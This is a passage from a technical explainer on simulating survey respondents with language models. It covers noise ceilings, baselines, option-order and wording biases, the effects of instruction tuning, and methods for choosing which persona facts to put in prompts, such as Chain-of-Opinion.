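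People's answers are more consistent when less time passes between surveys. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 US adults 150 GSS questions twice, about two weeks apart. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Researchers often use this test-retest accuracy to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score that any predictor could get.

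Many studies then divide a simulation's accuracy by retest accuracy. The best prompted simulation in that study, which used each person's interview and survey answers, was right 72.8% of the time, and 72.8/79.5 is 92%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, which the same division turns into 75%. A more useful calculation measures how much of the gap between the most common answer's accuracy and retest accuracy the simulation closed: (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% reported for simulations built from two-hour interviews is also a score divided by retest accuracy, so it does not mean that 85% of the answers matched.

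Do and colleagues report that COO beats the best earlier prompting method by 4.11% for ChatGPT. This is a relative gain. Accuracy rose by 2.08 percentage points, from 50.58% to 52.66%.

Test-retest accuracy isn't strictly a ceiling, because a model can exceed it. In the licensing example, if Carol is undecided and says "support" 60% of the time, two of her answers will agree 52% of the time, but a model that always predicts "support" will be right 60% of the time. Dividing 60% by 52% gives the model a score of 115%. Test-retest accuracy may also be too high, because people may remember what they said two weeks ago, which would make them look more consistent than their opinions are.

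Population scores have a ceiling because surveys are finite. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, give the expected squared error of a random sample of n people as

V/n, where V = Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ)

and θₖ is the true share choosing option k. For a 60/40 split V is 0.48, and a sample of 100 will typically miss each share by about 4.9 percentage points. A model that knew the exact truth would therefore appear to be about 5 points off when scored against that sample. Quadrupling the sample halves the error.

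Mao and colleagues estimated this ceiling by bootstrapping. They repeatedly sampled subsets of the votes in each poll, scored each subset against the full result as if it were a model's prediction, and got an average of 0.972. Predicting equal shares scored 0.701, so o3's 0.892 is about 70% of the way from that baseline to the ceiling. Smaller subsets would give a lower ceiling because they would match the full result less closely.

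The simulation can also be too small. Meister and colleagues calculate that 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would still differ from it by an average total variation of 0.115. A researcher who runs 30 personas and finds an error of that size learns little about the model, because sampling alone could produce it.

Bang and colleagues turn the sampling formula into a score of its own. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error, G, equals that of a random sample of r people:

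r = V / G

In the 60/40 example, predicting 50/50 gives G = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and is worth 24 respondents. Predicting 100/0 gives G = 0.32 and is worth one and a half. One question is far too few to judge a model. Across 961 questions, predicting equal shares was worth only 4 respondents, and the best of the 16 models was worth 23. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of that model's squared error, so a pollster with a single important question can't assume that the model's average accuracy applies to it.

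### Baselines

A baseline is a simple prediction that a method ought to beat. Each one rules out a different dull explanation for a good score.

| Baseline | What it uses | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or equal shares | The number of options | Blind guessing |
| Majority answer | Other people's answers to the question | Knowing only what is popular |
| No persona | The model's default answer | Success that owes nothing to the facts about the person |
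| Related survey result | Another population's answers to the question | Repeating opinion that is already on record |
| Simple regression | The same facts about the person, plus other people's answers | An ordinary statistical method doing as well on the same data |

Chance is the easiest baseline to beat, and beating it is rarely enough. On the GSS questions that Park and colleagues used, random guessing was right 35% of the time, and always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. Simulations built only from demographics reached 60.4%, so the demographic details added very little beyond the most common answer.

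The majority answer is hard to beat on accuracy but useless as a baseline for distributions, as the 100/0 example shows. For distributions, another population's real answers to the same question are a harder baseline to beat than equal shares. Bang and colleagues found that such answers were as useful as data from 10 respondents, and more useful than any of the five open models they tested.

COO's main results include a no-persona baseline, in which ChatGPT predicted people's answers correctly 46.60% of the time with no facts about them. With COO it reached 52.66%, so the facts and the method together added about six points. The other baselines in the main results are rival prompts. None always picks the most common answer or uses a regression, so the main results can't show how much of the 52.66% comes from knowing what Americans commonly think, or whether a language model was needed.

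There is some evidence for that last possibility. Huang and Lee fitted an ordered logit, a standard regression for ranked answers, to the same six attributes they gave their language models, and tested it on people left out of the fitting. It had a higher kappa than the language model in four of six comparisons, and they found no clear difference in the other two. With much richer data, Park and colleagues' best prompted simulation reached 72.8%, while a set of decision trees given demographics and other survey answers reached 72.6%.

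Regression has an advantage in these comparisons because it is fitted to other people's answers to the same question it has to predict. A pollster writing a new question has no such answers yet, so can't run the regression. If a few hundred people have already answered, the pollster should try the regression first.

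## Putting survey questions to a model

A pollster who has no answers yet to a new question, and so can't fit a regression, can ask a language model instead. The pollster then has to choose the prompt's wording, the order and labels of the answer options, and the instructions for the reply. Each of these choices can change the result, even before the prompt includes any information about Carol.

### Getting percentages out of a model

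To find out how Republicans divide on the gun question, the pollster can read the probability the model gives to each option's letter, which is the method used for OpinionQA. The pollster can also ask the question a few hundred times in separate runs and count the answers, or ask the model to state the percentages in a line such as "A: 15, B: 25, C: 35, D: 25".

Token probabilities and repeated sampling measure almost the same thing. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token at the rate given by its probability, so if it replies with only the letter of an answer, a large sample will match the token probabilities. Sampling takes more computation, but it works when a company reveals only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, or none at all. Stated percentages differ because the model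 describes the group instead of answering as one of its members.

Meister and colleagues showed why this matters with a weighted coin. They told a model the coin's chance of landing heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probability for "H" should have equalled the chance in the prompt, but it was often far off. The model came much closer when it stated the chance or wrote out 30 flips in one reply.

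Survey questions gave a similar result. The table shows the average total variation distance between each model's output and the real answers of groups such as Democrats or women, so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to every answer option would score 0.363.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
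| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Token probabilities did worse than equal shares in all three tests, while stated percentages did better for every model. Part of the gap between the first two columns is due to chance, since 30 answers are a small sample. The prompts named the group, and some also gave its real answers to five similar questions. Crowd workers who guessed the percentages for two of the three sets of questions scored 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. The crowd workers' score is easy to beat, because people often misjudge what supporters of the other party think.

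Later tests mostly gave the same result. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found that stated percentages beat token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model they compared. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared stated percentages with repeated sampling on nine tasks and found that the percentages tended to be more accurate. The main exceptions were models fine-tuned on records of human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second with repeated sampling and last with stated percentages. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), asking repeatedly for one travel destination produced almost no variety, while a single request for a distribution produced about 35 destinations.

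A pollster who needs simulated people as well as totals can draw each answer at random from the stated percentages, as Meister and colleagues suggest, but each simulated person's answers will then be unrelated to one another.

### Option order and labels

A model might put 70% of its probability on whichever option is labeled A and split the rest evenly. With the gun question's options in their usual order, its most likely answer would be that easy access contributes "a great deal" to violence. If the pollster reversed the options, its most likely answer would be "not at all". Averaging over all 24 possible orders would give every answer 25%.

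Real models behave a good deal like this. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, to 43 models. They shuffled the options and calculated

A-bias = P(the model picks label A) − 1/k

where k is the number of options. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer had the strongest. People who fill in a written survey tend to favour the option at the top of the list. The models favoured the letter A even when it wasn't at the top.

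After averaging over the shuffled orders, the researchers found that base models gave nearly equal shares to every answer, whatever the question. Their answers were close to even both on the respondent's sex, where Americans divide almost evenly, and on whether the respondent gave birth in the past year, where nearly all Americans answer "no". Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question but did not generally come closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

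Text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. A model can be this confident on each prompt and still spread its probability evenly across the answers on average, if it favours one letter and that letter labels different answers as the options are reordered.

A model that gives near-even answers will seem closest to evenly divided groups, as with Mongolia. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had found that people over 65 and widowed people were poorly represented. People over 65 also gave the least even answers of any age group, and widowed people gave the least even answers of any marital group. Their low scores may therefore be weak evidence of what the models learned from their training text.

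The original study found that the models' adjusted answers were more evenly spread than people's. Some later papers describe this result differently. For example, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, summarise it as models matching the majority response, which is nearly the reverse.

Order effects persist in more recent tests. *CogBias* (2026) found that three models picked the first option 78.1% of the time in its tests of response bias, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's remedy, reversing the scale in half of the samples, corrects the average but not the shape of the distribution. For the imaginary model above, mixing the two orders gives 40, 10, 10 and 40 percent, which would make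 any group look polarised.

### Wording and leading questions

Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with whatever statement a question presents, and that they respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow". If models shared these biases, a pollster could use them to find faults in a questionnaire before paying for respondents. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do, using 2,578 pairs of questions, each made up of a Pew question and an altered version of it. In one pair, the original was a neutral question about national unity, and the altered version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now".

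None of the nine models reacted as people do to all five kinds of alteration. All nine changed their answers in response to typos or scrambled letters, which earlier research suggests people read past. Training with human feedback made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to leading wording but more sensitive to typos. The researchers did not give the altered questions to people, so they could compare only the direction of each effect, not its size, with older studies.

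More recent work finds that models have their own response biases. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-4o, and found that in English they were biased towards "no", whereas people tend towards "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models had strong biases on yes/no logic questions, some towards "yes" and others towards "no". Correcting for one model's bias could therefore worsen another's.

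### Forced choices and open answers

Many models don't pick an option unless the prompt requires it. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire. It has four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. Four models never chose an option, and the model that chose most often did so in 76% of cases. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't choose an option, 63 argued both sides of the statement, 22 argued one side and 6 refused to answer.

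The researchers then tried more forceful prompts, one of which told the model that the user would otherwise lose their job. These prompts worked on some models but hardly at all on GPT-4. The resulting answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

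Removing the options changed the answers again. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it had to choose an option but mostly disagreed when it had to write something like a blog post. It never switched from disagreement to agreement. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the form in which people will use them. For an assistant that writes Carol's letter to the school board, that means testing the letters it writes. A pollster who wants to compare a model with survey results still needs the survey's options.

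All of these prompts asked for the model's own opinion. A persona gives the model more information, but its answers can still depend on how the prompt is written. Huang and Lee changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers by rewriting a prompt that already contained six facts about each person. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites audits from 2025 and 2026 in which order, wording and labels still affected results on moral, cultural and political tests.

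### Why instruction-tuned models settle on one answer

Base models learn to predict text by many different writers. Let p be the distribution of what people wrote and q the model's probabilities. Training a base model reduces

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

which becomes very large if q is near zero for something people do write. The safest course is to leave some probability on every view that appears in the text.

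Training on human ratings works differently. Hu and colleagues describe it as reducing KL(q‖σ) = Σ q log(q/σ), where q is the model's distribution over replies and σ is a distribution that gives highly rated replies more probability. An answer the model never gives adds nothing to this sum, so the model can drop a minority view and concentrate on one reply that raters like without increasing the sum much.

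SimBench tests the consequences on 20 datasets of human answers, with 45 models. Its score is essentially

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, equal shares))

so 0 is no better than equal shares and 100 is perfect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.80, the best base model scored 15.90, and ten models scored below zero. Tuning usually helped large models. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, rose from 1.21 to 16.56.

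The benefit of tuning depended on how much people disagreed. The researchers measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the options get equal shares. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people nearly agreed, made no difference at an entropy of about 0.8, and lowered scores above that. The hundred Republicans' answers on guns have an entropy of 0.97, which is in the range where tuning tends to lower scores.

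This comparison is flawed because Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned ones for percentages. The base models' success on divisive questions also doesn't prove that they have learned who disagrees with whom. They may give nearly equal shares to every answer, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, which would put them close to the truth whenever people are evenly divided.

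The narrowness of tuned models is easier to confirm. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 and found their answers much less varied than people's. Raising the temperature spreads the answers out, but it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Their correction is

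qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ)

where pₖ is the model's probability for option k, rₖ is that option's number on the scale and T is the temperature. They choose β so that the average stays where it was. They set T using people's answers to other questions, so a pollster needs some human data to apply it.

Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't restore the variety in its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SimBench score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it reasoned first, and *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that written reasoning narrowed the distribution, apparently by committing the model to one justification. A narrower distribution is a drawback for estimating percentages, but not necessarily for predicting Carol's own answer.

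### Missing answers and refusals

Suppose 60 of 100 people support a law, 20 oppose it and 20 don't know. Researchers often drop the "don't know" answers, which turns the result into 75% and 25%. A model that matches those figures gets a perfect score, even though they leave out a fifth of the people surveyed. Abels and colleagues exclude questions that 20% or more of a country's respondents did not answer. This makes the human percentages more reliable but also removes the questions people may be most uncertain about or reluctant to answer.

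Refusals need to be handled separately, since they don't mean the simulated person is undecided. Tjuatja and colleagues repeated each question until they got a valid answer, and dropped GPT-4 because it so rarely gave one. If a model declines 90 times in 100 and answers "support" the other ten, repeating the question gives a result of 100% support. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) instead flags refusals and unreadable replies as invalid.

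A model can also give a valid answer that leaves out disreputable views. On questions about manipulativeness and conspiracy theories, even the best models in SimBench often did worse than a baseline that assigns an equal share of responses to each option. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages models from imitating people who hold such views.

### Survey results in the training data

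A model may predict a poll well because it has read the results. Hu and colleagues think this has little effect on SimBench. Most of its data is in specialised files that web-scraping tools can't read as text, and a model that had seen the individual answers would still have to total them for each group. They add that even the best models score only about 60 on OpinionQA, which seems too low for memorised answers.

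These arguments make wholesale memorisation unlikely, but they are not a test for it. Pew also publishes its main findings as web articles that include the percentages, and a model could remember some of them without scoring 100. Memorisation probably affects stated percentages most, because news reports contain the same kind of figure. It should affect predictions of Carol's own answers less, since no article reports them. The cleanest test uses a survey whose results came out after the model's training text ended, as the 2020 election results did for GPT-3.

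### A short protocol

*QSTN* (2025) describes software that automates several of these steps.

1. Choose the form of the reply to suit the job. For a group's percentages, ask an instruction-tuned model to state them, and read token probabilities from a base model.
2. Shuffle the options. With four options, four prompts are enough to put each one in each position once. Such rotations look odd on an ordered scale, so run the original and reversed orders too, and try numbers in place of letters.
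3. Reword the question several times without changing its meaning. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) averages a model's distributions over such paraphrases.
4. Repeat every version often enough to tell the effect of the wording from chance. Running a single version a thousand times gives a precise estimate for that version only.
5. Count "don't know" answers, refusals and unreadable replies separately, and publish all three counts.
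6. Report the average together with the lowest and highest results across versions, and name the model, prompts and temperature. If support is 45% in one order and 65% in the other, publish both figures alongside the average of 55%.

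## Choosing which facts about a person to include

A long survey gives a pollster a dozen of Carol's attributes and perhaps a hundred of her opinions. Current models could read all of them, but a reason to leave some out is that facts unrelated to guns might push the model towards a wrong answer. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that a few well-chosen opinions help.

### Past opinions and demographics

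Hwang and colleagues began by checking how far people with identical demographics agree. They paired OpinionQA respondents who had the same recorded region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status and income, and compared their answers using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the two people gave the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The scores clustered around 0.5. If two people would match on 40% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they actually match on 70%. In one example, two Asian women, both political independents, disagreed about how important it is for parents who own guns to keep them all unloaded. One called it essential, and the other called it important but not essential.

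Ideology predicts opinions better on some topics than on others. On political views, 16% of all pairs of people held similar opinions, compared with 38% of pairs with the same ideology. On guns, the figures were 45% and 53%, so knowing that Carol is a conservative helps us predict her view of guns less than we might expect. Hwang's team also stress that about 80% of like-minded pairs had different ideologies, a weak finding because about 84% of all pairs did.

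Their remedy was to add past opinions. For each topic they sampled 100 people, set aside a fifth of each person's answers as known opinions and had text-davinci-003 predict the rest. To pick the opinions for a given question, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

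sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The prompt included the eight past opinions closest to the new question. For the question about legal gun sales, Carol's opinion on illegal gun sales would probably rank near the top.

| Facts in the prompt | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% |
| Three closest opinions | 51% |
| Eight closest opinions | 52% |
| Demographics, ideology and up to 16 opinions | 51% |
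| Demographics, ideology and three closest opinions | 53% |
| Demographics, ideology and eight closest opinions | 54% |

Three opinions alone did as well as all the demographics plus up to 16 opinions. Each figure is uncertain by about a point, so the difference between three and eight opinions may be due to chance.

The benefit varied by topic. Adding the eight closest opinions to the demographics and ideology raised accuracy from 51% to 63% on guns, but lowered it from 49% to 48% on automation. A past opinion can also mislead the model. One respondent, a Black Democrat, had said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. When given that fact, the model wrongly predicted the same answer for "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement", a question it had gotten right without it.

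All of these opinions came from the same Pew survey as the question, so when the model predicted a person's answer about guns, it usually had that person's other answers about guns. An assistant that knows Carol from conversations about recipes and her grandchildren has no information so closely related to the question, so we shouldn't expect the same gain.

### The distraction test

Do and colleagues tested how much irrelevant facts harm a model's predictions on 197 questions about guns. Two undergraduates and ChatGPT voted on which of a respondent's twelve attributes were relevant to each question, and the majority decided. The researchers first gave a model only the relevant attributes, then added one irrelevant attribute, then three, then all of them. Each prediction was the most common of five sampled answers.

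Adding one irrelevant attribute changed about 30% of ChatGPT's predictions, or about 59, but its accuracy fell only from 37.56% (74 correct answers) to 35.53% (70). Most of the changes must therefore have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out. If, for example, 12 predictions went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, chance could easily explain the net loss of four, because 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about half the time.

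The 30% figure mainly shows that the predictions were unstable. Sampled answers can change between runs of the same prompt, and the test included no repeat run for comparison. The other results make it more believable that irrelevant attributes do some harm. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also lost four correct answers, and both models lost more as the number of irrelevant attributes increased.

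The researchers counted the eight past opinions closest to the question as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. Adding three irrelevant opinions reduced ChatGPT's correct answers by about seven and Llama's by about eleven. Adding the remaining irrelevant opinions as well raised the number by a few.

Another weakness of the attribute test is that the annotators looked at each respondent's true answer when they judged relevance. Suppose Carol's party suggests she would answer "not too much", but she answered "a fair amount". An annotator who knows this may call her party irrelevant, and the model will then do better without it. Pollsters can't select facts this way because they don't know the answer in advance, so the scores for the relevant-only prompt may be higher than real selection could achieve.

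### How Chain-of-Opinion selects facts

In Chain-of-Opinion (COO), the model itself does the selecting. The first step filters the explicit persona:

E_rel = G([E, Q])

E is the list of twelve attributes, Q is the question with its answer options, and G is the model's output when it receives both. The prompt instructs the model to work out step by step which attributes are useful for the question and list them. On average, ChatGPT kept 4.79 of the twelve, while Mistral 7B, another small open model, kept 8.83.

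The second step ranks the implicit persona:

I_rel = top_K(G([I, Q]))

The set I contains about 20 of a person's past opinions in random order. The model sorts them from most to least useful for answering the new question, and COO keeps the first K (eight in the basic version). Do's team ranks opinions because they can be more or less relevant, whereas it treats an attribute as either relevant or not. COO's other two steps turn the selected facts into an answer.

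The table shows how each kind of selection performed on the 5,603 test questions, without any of COO's special reasoning. Where it gives two figures, they come from two random draws.

| Facts in the prompt | ChatGPT | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All attributes, eight closest opinions | 50.22% | 44.16% |
| Attributes filtered by the model, eight closest opinions | 50.64% | 44.99% |
| The same number of attributes kept at random, eight closest opinions | 49.47%, 48.85% | 42.23%, 43.36% |
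| All attributes, eight opinions ranked highest by the model | 51.03% | 45.86% |
| All attributes, eight opinions picked at random | 48.13%, 49.21% | 44.58%, 43.84% |
| Both COO steps | 51.19% | 45.23% |

Filtering the attributes raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 0.42 percentage points, or about 24 questions out of 5,603. Deleting attributes at random did worse than deleting none, so the model chose attributes better than chance, but leaving the useless ones in did little harm. Once the model had ranked the opinions, filtering added only 0.16 points for ChatGPT and lowered Mistral's accuracy by 0.63. Ranking helped more, adding 0.81 points for ChatGPT and 1.70 for Mistral. For Mistral, the eight closest opinions were no better than eight random ones.

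On all 15 topics, citizenship was among the three attributes ChatGPT dropped most often. Race was among them on 13. Dropping citizenship makes sense if nearly everyone in the sample is a citizen. Race is harder to explain. Do and colleagues suggest that models may avoid it as sensitive information, or that it has little connection with these opinions. If models do avoid race because it is sensitive, the filter will sometimes discard a useful fact. The filter makes other mistakes too. When asked which attributes matter to a person's opinion on whether sexual harassment holds women back in business, ChatGPT kept only gender and marital status. An annotator objected that education and age were missing. ChatGPT also dropped party and ideology, which probably matter as well.

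Some rankings are even odder. One question asked whether it is good or bad that most people look up to womanly women. ChatGPT's list of the eight most useful opinions included whether the respondent smoked and whether outsourcing had affected their career, but not their view on how much pressure men face to join in when other men talk about women sexually.

To see how far the ranking depends on the order of the list, the researchers ranked the opinions for 300 questions five times, each time in a different order, and measured the overlap between every two selections A and B:

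overlap = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

When eight opinions were selected, two selections shared about five of them, an overlap of about 0.6. Two random selections of eight from 20 would share 3.2 on average, an overlap of 0.4. The choices were therefore more consistent than random ones but still varied considerably. Accuracy hardly changed, though, with ChatGPT scoring between 50.95% and 51.11% across three different orders. Many of Carol's opinions about guns are probably about equally useful for predicting her other opinions on guns, which would also explain why elaborate selection helps so little.

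### Letting survey data choose

A pollster with enough data can choose facts that predict people's answers, without needing a model to judge which facts are relevant. If people who worry about mass shootings tend to give a particular answer about gun sales, that worry is a useful fact, however the question about it is worded. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht et al., 2026) compares six ways of choosing five facts for each question.

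| Method | How it chooses | Uses answers to the target question? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Takes the five variables most strongly correlated with the answers | Yes |
| Random forest | Fits many decision trees to predict the answers and takes the five variables that help most | Yes |
| Semantic similarity | Takes the five questions closest in meaning, by embedding | No |
| Response variation | Takes the five questions that divide people most, the same five for every target | No |
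| Set selection | Shows a model all the other questions and asks for the best five | No |
| Scoring | Asks a model to rate each question's importance from 0 to 100 and takes the top five | No |

The data came from the US and German general social surveys and the US and German parts of the World Values Survey. The researchers chose 20 target questions from each survey and tested six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They had a model predict each respondent's answer in a separate prompt, added up the predictions, and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the resulting distribution and the real one.

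Correlation did best, ahead of semantic similarity and both methods that relied on a model's judgment. The random forest also beat both judgment-based methods. Asking a model for a set of five questions worked better than asking it to score the questions one at a time. The methods ranked in much the same order across both model families and all four surveys.

The models were also inconsistent. In set selection, the fact that the smallest models chose most often for a given question appeared in only about 15% of runs, compared with 57% for Llama 3.3 70B. When models scored each question separately, rankings from different runs agreed only weakly to moderately. To compensate, the researchers ran each selection up to 100 times and used the facts that ranked highest overall. COO ranks the opinions only once, so it can't reduce the inconsistency this way. Newer models may choose more consistently,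 since Llama 3.3 is two years old and consistency generally improved with size.

Correlation, like regression, needs existing answers to the target question, so these results don't show that COO should switch to it. Fröhling and colleagues had at least 500 answers for every target and often several thousand. Someone with that many answers from a representative sample already knows roughly how the population divides, and needs a simulation only for people who weren't asked. A small pilot survey would be less reliable, because with 300 respondents and 300 candidate facts, the strongest correlation produced by chance would be nearly 0.2.

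The two studies also measure success differently, since COO's tests score individual answers while Fröhling's team scored the whole distribution. COO's ranking prompt includes what Carol said, so the model can choose different facts for different people. In the comparison of six methods, every respondent to a survey got the same five questions for a given target. The fairest available comparison is between semantic similarity and the model's own choice, since neither needs answers to the target question. In COO's experiments, the model's choice scores about a point higher.

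### When a persona helps

Fröhling and colleagues suspected that personas help more on some questions than on others, depending on what they call human response variation, meaning how much people's answers differ. For questions whose options have no natural order, they use normalised entropy, as SimBench did:

H / log₂ n, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people choosing option i and n is the number of options. For ordered scales they use a measure called dissention. It numbers the options from 1 to n and takes account of how far each answer lies from the average, μ:

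Dis = −Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |xᵢ − μ| / (n − 1))

Both run from 0 to 1, but they can disagree sharply, as these three sets of answers to the gun question show.

| Shares from "a great deal" to "not at all" (%) | Normalised entropy | Dissention |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 25, 35, 25 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 50, 0, 0, 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0, 50, 50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Entropy is the same for the last two rows because it ignores how far apart the chosen options are. Dissention is four times higher when people split between the two ends of the scale than when they split between the middle options.

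For each survey, the 20 target questions were the ten whose answers varied least and the ten whose answers varied most. Hardly any Germans would object to an unmarried couple as neighbours, for instance, but Germans divide almost evenly on whether most people can be trusted. Personas brought the models closer to the real distribution on the contested questions, but the models came closer without them on questions where people mostly agreed, with some exceptions in the German general social survey.

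The researchers suggest that a model without a persona tends to give the majority answer. This works well when nearly everyone agrees, and extra facts can then only make the model less accurate. When people are divided, the model needs to know something about each person to predict their answer.

Some of the improvement may come from variety alone. Without a persona, every simulated respondent gets the same prompt and the model tends to give the same answer, which is a large error when people are evenly split. Different personas spread the answers out, which improves a population-level score even if the wrong simulated people give each answer. Every selection method beat the no-persona prompt, including the one that used the same five divisive questions for every target. Relevance must also help, because selecting facts by correlation did better still, but the study didn't test randomly chosen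 facts to separate the two effects.

Demographics chosen without regard to the question improve individual accuracy much less. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) described each American respondent to two small open models using the same eight attributes, and tested the models on 31 World Values Survey questions. Adding the persona changed Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 37.0% to 36.6% and Qwen3 4B's from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%. The persona had little effect on accuracy for most questions, but raised or lowered it a lot for a few.

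The effect also differed between groups. Llama's accuracy rose by about three points among the 45 people with the least education and fell by about two among Christians outside the main denominations. Estimates for such small groups are noisy, but a pollster comparing groups should still check each one, because average accuracy can stay steady while it rises in one group and falls in another.

Demographics also added little in COO's tests. Compared with giving ChatGPT no facts about a person, including the twelve attributes raised its accuracy by 0.56 percentage points, and including the eight closest opinions raised it by 2.62 points.

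With a small sample of human answers, a pollster can run a quick regression to check whether a persona is likely to help before paying for a simulation. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used facts about the people who label texts for language research to predict their labels. In many tasks, those facts explained less than 10% of the variance. On survey questions, persona prompts had little effect when the facts about a person explained little of the variance, but large instruction-tuned models used those facts well when they explained a lot.

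### Fuller portraits

Some researchers have instead given models much more to read. Moon and colleagues introduced the Anthology method in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024). A model first writes many life stories in response to an open prompt such as "Tell me about yourself", then answers demographic questions as each narrator. The researchers pick a set of narrators whose demographics match the population they want, and have the model answer the survey as each of them. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), Kang and colleagues lengthened the stories by generating them as interviews with several questions, and had a model check them for consistency.

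Yu, Suh and colleagues (*Anamnesis*, 2026) built a public website around this method, with 34,907 ready-made backstories. Each backstory has probabilities for the narrator's traits instead of fixed labels. If a narrator is a woman with probability 0.9, over 65 with probability 0.7 and a Southerner with probability 0.5, the backstory's match score for "Southern women over 65" is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. The site can rank all the backstories by this score and use the highest-scoring ones.

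The researchers tested it on about 20 questions from three Pew surveys, using Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are average Wasserstein distances from the real answers, so lower is better.

| Survey | Better of two demographic prompts | Backstories | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and food issues | 0.235 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Political typology | 0.346 | 0.218 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.081 |

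Backstories closed 41% to 50% of the gap between the demographic prompts and the human reference. This is a substantial gain, but the test used only one small model and few questions. The stories may also reproduce stereotypes, because a model generated both the stories and the guesses about their narrators' demographics.

None of this helps much in predicting Carol's own answer, because a backstory describes an imaginary woman who shares Carol's known traits but whose childhood and opinions were invented to fill in missing facts. Backstories can still add realistic variety to a simulated population.

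A persona based on real behaviour avoids that problem, but only if the behaviour is relevant to the survey. In Lee, Perelli and colleagues' *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote descriptions of people from their film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys, and guessed their demographics from the same records. To simulate a group, the researchers took 30 personas who seemed to belong to it, asked each for percentages, and averaged the answers.

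They compared the personas with a much simpler prompt that stated only the group's defining attribute, such as "You are male". Across five target surveys and seven outside sources of personas, the personas had a lower total variation distance than the simple prompt in only 4 of 30 combinations. On the GSS, the distance was 0.151 for the simple prompt, 0.163 for personas from shopping histories, and 0.169 for those from film reviews.

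Part of the problem was that the model often guessed people's demographics wrongly, so a woman's persona could be grouped with the men's. When the researchers sorted personas taken from other surveys by the respondents' recorded demographics, the error fell in all twelve combinations they tried, but the personas still did better than the single attribute in only six.

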